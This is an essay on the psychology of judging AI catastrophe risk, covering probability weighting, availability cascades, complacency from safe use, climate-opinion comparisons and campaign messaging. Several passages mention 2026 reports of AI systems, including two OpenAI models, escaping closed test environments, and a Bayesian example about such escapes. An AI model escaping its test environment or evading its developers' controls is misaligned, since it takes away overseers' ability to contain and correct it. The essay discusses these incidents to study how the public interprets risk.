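Humanity has to survive every risk, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Elga and colleagues give an example with two risks, one with a 4% chance of survival and the other with 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, although it looks worse. It more than doubles the overall chance of survival, to 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%, while the other option doubles it, to 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

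Participants gave more money to risks that money could reduce easily, as they should have, but they divided the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. A simple model of their choices in the first experiment suggested that they responded about 80% as strongly as they should have to how much money could help, but only about a quarter as strongly as they should have to the chance of survival. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster did not correct this. Telling people how many times higher the chance of surviving each risk would be if they spent the whole budget on that risk did not correct it either, although many found that version confusing and 59% failed a check on whether they were following the task.

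The mistake matters most when survival is unlikely. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, adding one percentage point to the lower chance improves the overall chance of survival ten times as much as adding it to the higher one. If the chances are 90% and 99%, it helps only 1.1 times as much. Someone who thinks every catastrophe is unlikely would therefore lose little by ignoring the difference, but someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70%, as many in the Harvard audience did, could lose a lot.

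The experiment did not mention AI, and its disasters were usually not rare, since the chances of survival ranged from 1% to 99%. The participants also had a fixed budget, so their choices do not show whether people would spend too much or too little on existential risks as a whole.

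## The argument that description inflates fear of AI catastrophe

If people give extra weight to rare events they have read about, public fear of AI catastrophe may be larger than the danger warrants. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The public knows of AI catastrophe only from description, because none has happened.
2. People overweight rare events that they know from description.
3. Public alarm about AI catastrophe therefore exceeds what its probability warrants, and governments should discount it.

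No prominent critic of AI warnings seems to have made this argument in terms of the description–experience gap, so this version is a reconstruction. Pew's finding that people refer to films when they describe the dangers of AI fits the first premise. The second premise comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on described gambles.

The closest published argument for this conclusion is an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker writes that people are bad at judging small probabilities and instead imagine scenarios, so they may worry as much about a science-fiction plot as about a real hazard. His claim is about overestimating small probabilities, whereas the description–experience gap concerns overweighting them in decisions.

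Pinker also argues that too much alarm can do harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. People also have a limited capacity for worry, so exotic dangers might distract them from climate change and nuclear war. The University of Zurich experiments found no such distraction from AI's present harms, which gives some reason to doubt this last point. However, they did not test concern about climate change or nuclear war.

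### Probability neglect

On the 1992 curve, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 4%. Some research suggests that the exaggeration could be much larger when the loss is frightening. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people who feel a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. They would respond to a 10% risk and a 1% risk in much the same way, whereas someone following the 1992 curve would give the 10% risk about four times as much weight.

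Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to get out of an imaginary study that might end badly for them. The median answers were:

| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People said they would pay 70% as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as to avoid a near-certain one. For a $20 loss, the figure was under 6%. The question was hypothetical, however, and an electric shock is much less serious than a catastrophe.

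Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question mentioned cancer without describing it, the average payment rose from $71 for a one-in-a-million risk to $194 for a one-in-100,000 risk. When the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the average rose from $133 to $241. The vivid wording seemed to make people less sensitive to the odds, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Overall, payments only roughly doubled for a tenfold increase in risk.

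Research by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein cites, found a larger effect. People felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, when the risk was the same. Outrage at the nuclear waste had almost as much effect on how threatened they felt as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Even when the researchers compared the danger with more familiar ones, outrage had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference.

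Worry may be especially insensitive to probability. In another experiment that Sunstein describes, the chance of a loss affected how much people would pay for risky investments but had little effect on how worried they said they were. If the same is true of worry about AI, a poll that finds widespread worry is little evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is or what they would give up to prevent one.

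Probability neglect strengthens the second premise, but it does not always lead to excessive concern. In the shock experiment, people offered only $3 more to avoid the shock when it was almost certain. If the danger from AI is high, people who neglect probability will respond too weakly to it. Sunstein adds that people who feel warmly about a product tend to overlook its risks, even when those risks are not small.

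### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how alarm can grow as it passes from one person to another. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. Suppose three neighbours say a chemical is dangerous. A fourth has slight doubts but agrees, assuming the others know something. A fifth now sees four people in agreement, although the fourth added no information.

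In a reputational cascade, people go along with the prevailing view because they want approval. Informational and reputational cascades both get people talking about the danger more, and people tend to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. More people then repeat the warning. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and call those who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

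Their main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. A neighbourhood later grew up around it. In 1978, after tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements, Lois Gibbs, a resident, began going door to door to organise protests. She and other campaigners later decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Anyone who questioned the alarming health studies risked fierce criticism.

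New York agreed to move 239 families away from Love Canal. A panel of experts then reviewed the evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed a law to clean up abandoned waste sites and had allocated $13.6 billion for it by 1994. According to Kuran and Sunstein, nobody had proved that the canal ever posed a significant risk. They chose the case to illustrate a costly mistake, and their conclusion is based only on the health research available in 1999.

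A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein's other examples include campaigns against smoking, which is deadly regardless of how people came to worry about it. They write that such campaigns often benefit society by drawing attention to ignored problems.

The alarm over AI in September 2026 had some features of a cascade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that chance amplification early on could explain some of the difference. Public opposition to data centres had also grown, so more people were ready to listen to criticism of AI companies.

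Other commentators point to people's motives for spreading such warnings. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" in which companies and commentators use frightening predictions to win an audience. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings can also advertise how powerful the technology is. That would make some AI companies availability entrepreneurs, but the motive fits Coxon poorly because Coxon had just left an AI company.

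But the fact that people viewed the post doesn't mean they believed it, and poll respondents gave Quinnipiac much the same answers about whether AI would do more harm than good after the warning as before it. Some of Coxon's supporters also had knowledge of their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and two other safety researchers at the company backed Coxon's account. They may have influenced one another as colleagues, but they were not simply copying a popular post. Lichtenberg concludes that the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

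### Whether the premises fit AI

Many people have used AI every day for years. If that harmless use counts as experience of the risk, the first premise is false for them, and research on people who have had both a warning and safe experience is the better guide to how they judge the risk.

The second premise concerns rare events, but the probabilities people hear are often not small. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the odds discussed in September as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. On the 1992 curve for losses, a 20% chance has a weight of about 26%, or 1.3 times its probability. Above about 38%, the curve predicts that people will underweight the probability.

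The Harvard audience's median estimate was 50% before Soares's talk and 70% afterwards. The curve gives these estimates weights of 45% and about 59%, so if it applies, a typical audience member would act as if the danger were smaller than they believed. The talk seems to have changed the audience's beliefs rather than the weight they gave them. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had really changed their minds.

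The inflation argument fits people who gave the most common answer in the 2023 survey, about 1%, better than those who gave the median answer, 15%. The curve predicts that people will overweight a 1% probability by a factor of four, but a 15% probability by a factor of only 1.4.

Another difficulty is that researchers measure overweighting against a known probability, and AI catastrophe has no agreed probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they discuss a late 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", who have training in forecasting. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

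Suppose someone acts as if the chance were 4%. If the superforecasters' median is right, that person is overweighting the danger about tenfold. If the AI experts' median is right, the error is small, and if 12% is right, the person is underweighting the danger by a factor of three. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these estimates has a sound basis. If they are right, nobody can show that the public is overweighting the true probability.

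Sunstein's criticism of probability neglect has a similar limit. *Probability Neglect* allows that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. A later article by Sunstein, *‘We simply do not know’*, considers this approach, called maximin, for several hazards, including AI. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, taking the second seems sensible.

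An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits this rule. But the choice is harder when avoiding disaster means giving up a lot, and Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner says the rule should apply only to realistic threats, and many critics of AI warnings deny that extinction is one.

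People's behaviour also shows little sign of overweighting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and lists reluctance to think about death as one obstacle. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Wiggins expects most people would hold off, and finds it strange that comparable warnings about AI have not provoked anything like the same reaction.

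Like Sunstein, Wiggins appeals to the influence of emotion on judgments of risk, but does so to explain why people are too calm. An older forum post, *People neglect small probability events*, also suggests that many people dismiss the risk from AI entirely because it falls below some threshold. Inaction is weak evidence of calm, since one person can do little about the danger. Still, researchers cannot use the psychology of emotion to show that people fear AI too much without first finding out what people feel about it.

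### From exaggerated concern to a small risk

If the public does overweight AI catastrophe, people's concern is out of proportion to the probability they believe in, but this would not show that the actual probability is low.

Someone who believes that the chance of human extinction from AI is 1% but acts as if it were 4% would correct the error by acting on 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, compared with 320 million at 4%. Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* that a one-in-500,000 risk deserves a good deal of attention from regulators if 200 million people face it, and the expected loss in that case is only 400 lives.

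The correction therefore changes a decision only when a precaution is worth its cost at 4% but not at 1%. A safety measure that lowered the risk by a tenth would save an average of 32 million lives at 4% and 8 million at 1%. Many measures would be worth their cost at either probability, though a very expensive one might be worth it only at 4%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) makes the general point that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price wrote the paper because commentators on AI had been neglecting this principle.

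Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, so they dispute the estimates themselves. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes a disastrous change seem plausible too, and that people who already give high estimates may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They add that a good record in forecasting does not make someone's estimate of extinction trustworthy. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same figures except that they never go below 1%. A standard scoring method would need about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

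These are reasons to distrust high estimates, but they do not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside most reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions have to justify them. A reader replied that if the estimates are so unreliable, policies should also make sense in case the risk is high.

An argument that the danger is small has to be about AI itself, and some critics offer one. Pinker argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control of the world without testing it. But testing may not be enough. Lichtenberg mentions reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in 2026. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes the narrower claim that people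 need not worry about extinction by 2030, which someone could accept and still fear a later catastrophe.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to giving every imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance. The chance that 20 coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and the essay argues that probabilities in large systems are often close to 0 or 1. This is a good reason not to treat 1% as a minimum, but it doesn't show whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is close to 0 or close to 1. The essay therefore also relies on the fact that earlier technological revolutions slowed down, though whether AI will do the same depends on the technology.

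Past false alarms are also relevant. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions of ruin from nuclear war, overpopulation and pollution, and observes that civilisation has survived them all, though it concedes that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. Pinker's example is the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. The world spent $100 billion on preparations, but countries that had done little had no serious trouble either. That comparison is good evidence that the alarm was excessive, but nobody can make a similar one for human extinction.

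People sometimes try to dismiss the danger by explaining where the fear comes from. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who attribute public fear to fiction and culture, and another who attributes talk of extinction to male anxiety about status. Even if they are right about the cause, the danger could still be real, since a person can come to fear a real danger by watching a film about it.

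### Worry about risks that are hard to analyse

People may also worry more about AI than about other threats without making a mistake. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel imagines hearing about several possible threats to human survival and giving each a 10% chance of being a major one. Further research will probably show that any particular threat is less serious than it seemed. But some threats are much easier to study than others. Climate scientists can check their models against past changes in temperature, while researchers who study the risk from AI systems with the wrong goals have to rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments. Research therefore tends to reduce worry about the threats that are easier to study, while worry about AI stays where it was.

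For example, suppose there are five such threats and researchers can find out how serious four of them are. If the threats are independent, the chance that all four turn out to be minor is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The fifth then becomes the most worrying, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

Research would probably have shown the fifth threat to be minor too, but Garfinkel argues that the 10% estimate already allows for this, so people shouldn't discount the threat further. If research could settle the matter, the estimate would have a 90% chance of falling to 0 and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, which averages out at 10%. The worry will look excessive in hindsight nine times out of ten, but nobody can yet tell whether it will in this case.

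One reader of the post thought that 10% was too high a starting point. If 99 out of 100 such ideas would fall to 1% after closer study and the other would prove certain to kill everyone, the first estimate should be

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

Garfinkel replied that 10% was meant only for the most plausible threats, such as overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, when many serious people expected disaster. He said that most ideas, such as extinction through the collapse of honeybees, should start below 1%. Another reader argued that if people may soon build AI more powerful than themselves, even 50% might be a reasonable starting point. Garfinkel prefers a low starting point but admits that it is unclear how anyone should choose one. Because there is so little evidence, two careful people who start at 2% and 50% may still disagree almost as much after considering it.

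## The argument that uneventful experience breeds complacency about AI

Few people ever estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but many use AI every day at work or at home without anything terrible happening. If people give too little weight to rare events when they learn from experience, those uneventful days could leave the public too calm about AI. A psychologist made much the same argument about global warming in 2006, and it can now be checked against two decades of public opinion on climate.

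### Global warming as a test case

Elke Weber, who had run the card-deck experiments with Shafir and Blais, asked in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) why the public worried less about global warming than climate scientists did. She answered that few people had yet suffered noticeable harm from it. Even farmers and fishermen, whose income depends on the weather, might not see enough change from one year to the next to become alarmed. Some climate scientists had seen the effects in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, which could explain their greater concern, but they also knew the statistics better and were more used to relying on them.

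Weber's explanation relies on recency, which leads people to underweight a rare disaster until one strikes. Weber also argued that people act on a danger mainly when they feel afraid of it, and that experience frightens them more than statistics do. People would learn to take global warming seriously as they experienced more harm from it, but Weber warned that this might happen too late.

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by researchers at Yale and George Mason University, reports a survey of 1,068 US adults conducted in April 2026. It found that 66% were at least somewhat worried about global warming and 46% said they had personally experienced its effects. So at least 20% were worried without reporting any such experience.

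Worry has not risen steadily as the harm has grown, either. An earlier survey in the same series, reported by Zhang for the news site Truthout, found in September 2021 that 70% of respondents were worried and 55% thought global warming was already harming people in the United States. By 2026 the share who thought it was already doing harm had fallen to 47%. The drop in worry could be due to chance, but the drop in perceived harm probably is not. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from 57% to 39%. People may have been responding to how often they heard about the harm rather than how much of it they experienced.

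Politics also affects what people count as experience. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that eight in ten Democrats but only a third of Republicans said they had felt the effects of climate change. Differences in local weather are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. More time under the same climate has not brought the parties together either. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports that Republicans' worry fell to a new low of 6% in a year when national concern was close to its peak. *Seeing Is Believing* (Weber, 2020) holds that personal experience persuades people more than statistics do, but adds that people tend to notice whatever fits their existing beliefs.

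Studies of extreme weather avoid part of this problem, because a storm strikes people whatever their politics. Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz (2019), in *Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change*, measured concern before and after a hurricane and found that it rose. Other results are less consistent. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs*, a 2021 review, describes three ten-year American studies that linked hotter summers to stronger belief in the immediate effects of climate change, but also research that found no clear link between local temperatures and concern. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* reports that many studies found no effect or a complicated one.

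Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, offer a reason for the inconsistency. They combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, including heatwaves, droughts and river floods, people in more exposed countries were no more likely to support climate policies. Support was higher where wildfires were common and lower where heavy rain was, but neither result held up in further checks. But support rose with the belief that climate change had made such weather worse.

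The researchers knew only each person's country, so they could not tell who had been through a flood or a fire. People who already favour climate policies may also be more willing to blame the weather on climate change. Still, the result fits Weber's 2006 argument that a disaster would raise concern about global warming only if people saw a connection between the two. People whose homes flood usually learn from a description that climate change might be involved.

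### The tragedy of the uncommons

Global warming does its damage gradually, so people can learn from its early stages. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, discusses catastrophes that give people no such chance to learn. He named the problem after the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have a reason to take too much of it. Fishing crews who overfish a bay can watch their catches shrink for several years and then agree on limits, but a society cannot learn to prevent global catastrophes by going through several of them.

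Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, lists three reasons why societies neglect such risks:

- The unavailability heuristic: people have no example of the catastrophe to recall, so it seems unlikely.
- Mass numbing: people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims.
- Underdeterrence: the threat of punishment or lawsuits does too little to discourage people from creating the risk. A company cannot pay for damage far beyond its means, for example, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay.

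Wiener thinks the best case for acting early against a global catastrophe is that people cannot learn from experience, as they can with many other uncertain risks. Doctors may be unsure whether a new drug is safe, for example, but they can try it on a few volunteers and stop if something goes wrong. A global catastrophe might leave no chance to try again. Wiener does not endorse every precaution, since a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

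The public may worry more than experts do after a familiar disaster such as a plane crash, but Wiener expects experts to worry more about a rare global catastrophe, because they do not need a memorable example. The lecture summary discusses rare catastrophes in general, but in the later *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Wiener and Rowell (2025) look to climate policy for lessons about AI.

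### The argument applied to AI

Together, these ideas give a case for expecting complacency about AI:

1. More than a billion people use AI, and no catastrophe has followed.
2. Safe experience weakens warnings.
3. Nobody can sample an AI catastrophe in advance, and it may be impossible to recover from one.
4. Precautions will therefore come too late.

Laboratory evidence supports the claim about warnings. People who had already played 50 harmless rounds responded less to a warning than people who read it at the start. But that warning was about the same button they had been pressing, whereas most warnings about AI catastrophe concern more capable systems than the ones people have used.

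This difference could weaken the argument or make the problem worse. Users who recognise it have no reason to discount the warning because of their safe experience, but those who overlook it will be reassured by evidence about the wrong system. That is a worse mistake than the one in the laboratory, where the harmless rounds were at least weak evidence about the right button. Researchers could find out which response is more common by giving people a long safe run with one button, replacing it with a more powerful one and then warning them about the replacement.

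Opinion polls give little sign that using AI has reassured people. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, notes that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life rose from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, to 50% in September 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found in late 2025 that concern about losing control of AI, which is more relevant here, had held steady at around 60% in various polls. Harmless use may still have calmed people if the growing number of warnings offset the effect.

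Forecasters can try to make up for the missing experience. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate catastrophic harm from AI, intended as a check on both complacency and overreaction. However, the estimate would be another description, and people who have gone a long time without a catastrophe might discount it as they do other warnings.

A complacent public would not guarantee that precautions come too late. For the argument to hold, governments and companies must also be complacent, or must wait until the public demands action.

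### Experts who worry less

Wiener's prediction about experts does not fit the 2023 surveys, in which AI researchers gave a lower median probability of catastrophe than the public did. One reason may be that the public has memorable examples of AI catastrophe from films.

Experts are not uniformly calm, though. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 international experts judged that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. This judgment concerns severity, so someone can hold it while thinking such outcomes very unlikely.

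The researchers' lower estimates might even be a sign of complacency. Weber cites evidence that daily exposure to a hazard makes it seem less risky, and gives this as one reason technical experts worried much less about nuclear power than the public did. AI researchers have more uneventful experience with AI than almost anyone else. But nuclear engineers also knew more about reactors than the public did, and AI researchers may likewise have good reasons for their lower estimates. If proponents of the argument attribute experts' worry to understanding the danger and experts' calm to having grown used to AI, no survey of experts could count against the argument.

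### Laws without a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI without waiting for a catastrophe. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

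As recently as 2024, Kolt complained in the *Washington University Law Review* that proposals such as the European Union's AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks and neglected longer-term ones. The state laws show that legislators can respond to a danger nobody has experienced, so the argument is wrong if it means that governments never act before a disaster.

A weaker version of the argument, that governments act but do too little, could still hold. The three laws rely heavily on disclosure, reporting and audits, and a company might meet those requirements and still build something dangerous. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and its law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Whether the laws are strong enough depends on how large the risk is, which is the point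 in dispute.

The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, argues that the world is taking climate change seriously but barely responding to the possible loss of control over AI. It contrasts the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in climate spending with a few underfunded AI safety institutes. Part of the reason may be that people have experienced climate change but not a loss of control over AI, but the climate response also took forty years to build. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published a major report by 2001, when serious personal experience of global warming was still rare, according to Weber.

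Laws can also change opinion once people have lived with them. Weber cites British Columbia's carbon tax and New York City's smoking ban, which were unpopular at first but won support within a year or two. Politicians who wait for public demand before acting may therefore be waiting for support that would come only after they acted.

### Why concern may not lead to action

Supporters of the complacency argument can reply that the high concern people report in polls has had little other effect. Most of the voters in Jain's survey who thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct still did not include it among their two most important issues. Concern that seldom affects how people vote or what they are willing to give up looks much like complacency.

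Uneventful experience is only one possible cause of inaction. An opinion piece in TIME suggests that people have been passive about extinction from AI partly because there seemed to be no solution. People who feel helpless may do as little as people who feel safe, but a better policy proposal might prompt only the helpless ones to act.

The benefits of AI are another possible cause. In the warning experiments, people earned slightly more almost every time they pressed the risky button. Similarly, AI users save time or get answers today, but they have only read about the catastrophe. They might keep using AI for its benefits even if they gave the danger its full weight.

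People also tend to prefer benefits that come soon. Weber describes how this works against climate policy, which requires sacrifices now for uncertain benefits much later. Psychologists often represent the preference with a hyperbolic discount function:

V = A / (1 + kt)

Here A is the size of a cost or benefit, t is the delay in years, V is how much it matters to the person today, and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a restriction on AI would impose a cost of 60 when it began and bring a benefit of 100 a year later. If it began today, the cost would count as 60 and the benefit as 50, so the person would oppose it. If it began in five years, the cost would count as 60/6 = 10 and the benefit as 100/7, or about 14, so the person would support it. But when the five years were up, the person would want to postpone it again.

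This person can put off precautions indefinitely without underweighting the catastrophe or having any safe experience of AI. Weber points out that the formula mostly restates people's impatience rather than explaining it. But the formula does show why researchers cannot infer the effect of safe experience from people's delay.

People may also stop after one precaution. Weber found that farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one. Weber calls this the single-action bias and attributes it to the first step relieving people's worry. The farmers may also have lacked the money for a second step or had less need of one. If legislatures behave the same way, a reporting law could reduce the pressure for anything stronger.

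### The incidents of 2026

Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, but AI already causes smaller failures. MIT Sloan describes a tracker that connects AI risks to more than 1,400 incidents. In 2026, there were reports of AI systems escaping the closed environments where companies were testing them. People could take such an incident as a warning that developers cannot control their systems, or as reassurance because no catastrophe followed.

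Both reactions can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI development is on a dangerous course. If it is, the chance of an escape in a given year is 90%, and developers have a 60% chance of containing it. If it is not, the chance of an escape is 60%, and the chance of containing it is 95%. News of an escape should raise the person's estimate from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%.

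If the person then learns that the developers contained it, the estimate should fall to

(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

With these invented numbers, a contained escape is very slightly reassuring. If containment were mostly luck, and equally likely in both cases, the estimate would stay at 14%. Research on near misses suggests that people often miss this distinction and treat a lucky escape as a success.

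The climate evidence suggests that the explanation people hear will matter as much as the incident itself. Someone who sees a flood as ordinary bad weather has no reason to support a carbon tax, and someone who sees an AI's escape as an ordinary software fault has no reason to connect it with extinction. People who already worry about AI will probably see the same escape as a warning, so such incidents could divide opinion instead of shifting it in one direction.

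Warnings are also much easier to recognise after a disaster. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought it had been likely enough that the city was negligent. If an AI catastrophe occurs, some earlier incident may look like an obvious sign of it, but acting on that sign in advance would have required responding to every other incident that looked equally serious.

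### Campaigning on present harms

If people learn best from what they have experienced, campaigners might do better to talk about the harm AI is already doing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose lead author works for a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, recommends this approach. The paper argues that people find it hard to relate to a danger unconnected to their own lives.

To test the idea, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked which of four messages would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and which would be least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

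The method forces people to rank the 18 messages, so it cannot show how persuasive any of them is, or whether any would move people to act. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour, and the paper's focus groups give reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job losses as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that scored highest may therefore produce little political action.

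The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, is an awkward case for the advice. The paper counts it as a success in changing opinion and policy, although no such war had happened. Its explanation is that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe can work when people can connect it to something they know.

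Sceptics about extinction risk give similar advice for a different reason. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that it is more constructive to discuss real problems than hypothetical ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recommends spending most effort on urgent risks while recognising that more capable systems will eventually need further safeguards. These writers value attention to present harms for its own sake. The campaigners also want that attention to lead to protection against catastrophe, but it might not. A law that keeps children away from chatbots could satisfy people who worry about children and do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

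Concern about one danger can also displace concern about another. In an experiment Weber describes, Argentine farmers who read a forecast of bad weather for the coming season became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. The Zurich experiments found no such trade-off when people read about AI catastrophe, but they did not test whether a campaign about jobs would reduce concern about extinction. People might also come to treat job losses as the worst that AI can do, just as residents of flood plains treat the largest flood they remember as the worst that can happen.

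These drawbacks matter less when the same measure helps with both kinds of harm. Independent audits and incident reports, for example, could reveal a chatbot that endangers children as well as a system that evades its developers' controls. Campaigners could test their advice more directly by sending messages about jobs, children or extinction to randomly chosen groups, then recording how many people in each group contacted a representative and which laws they asked for.
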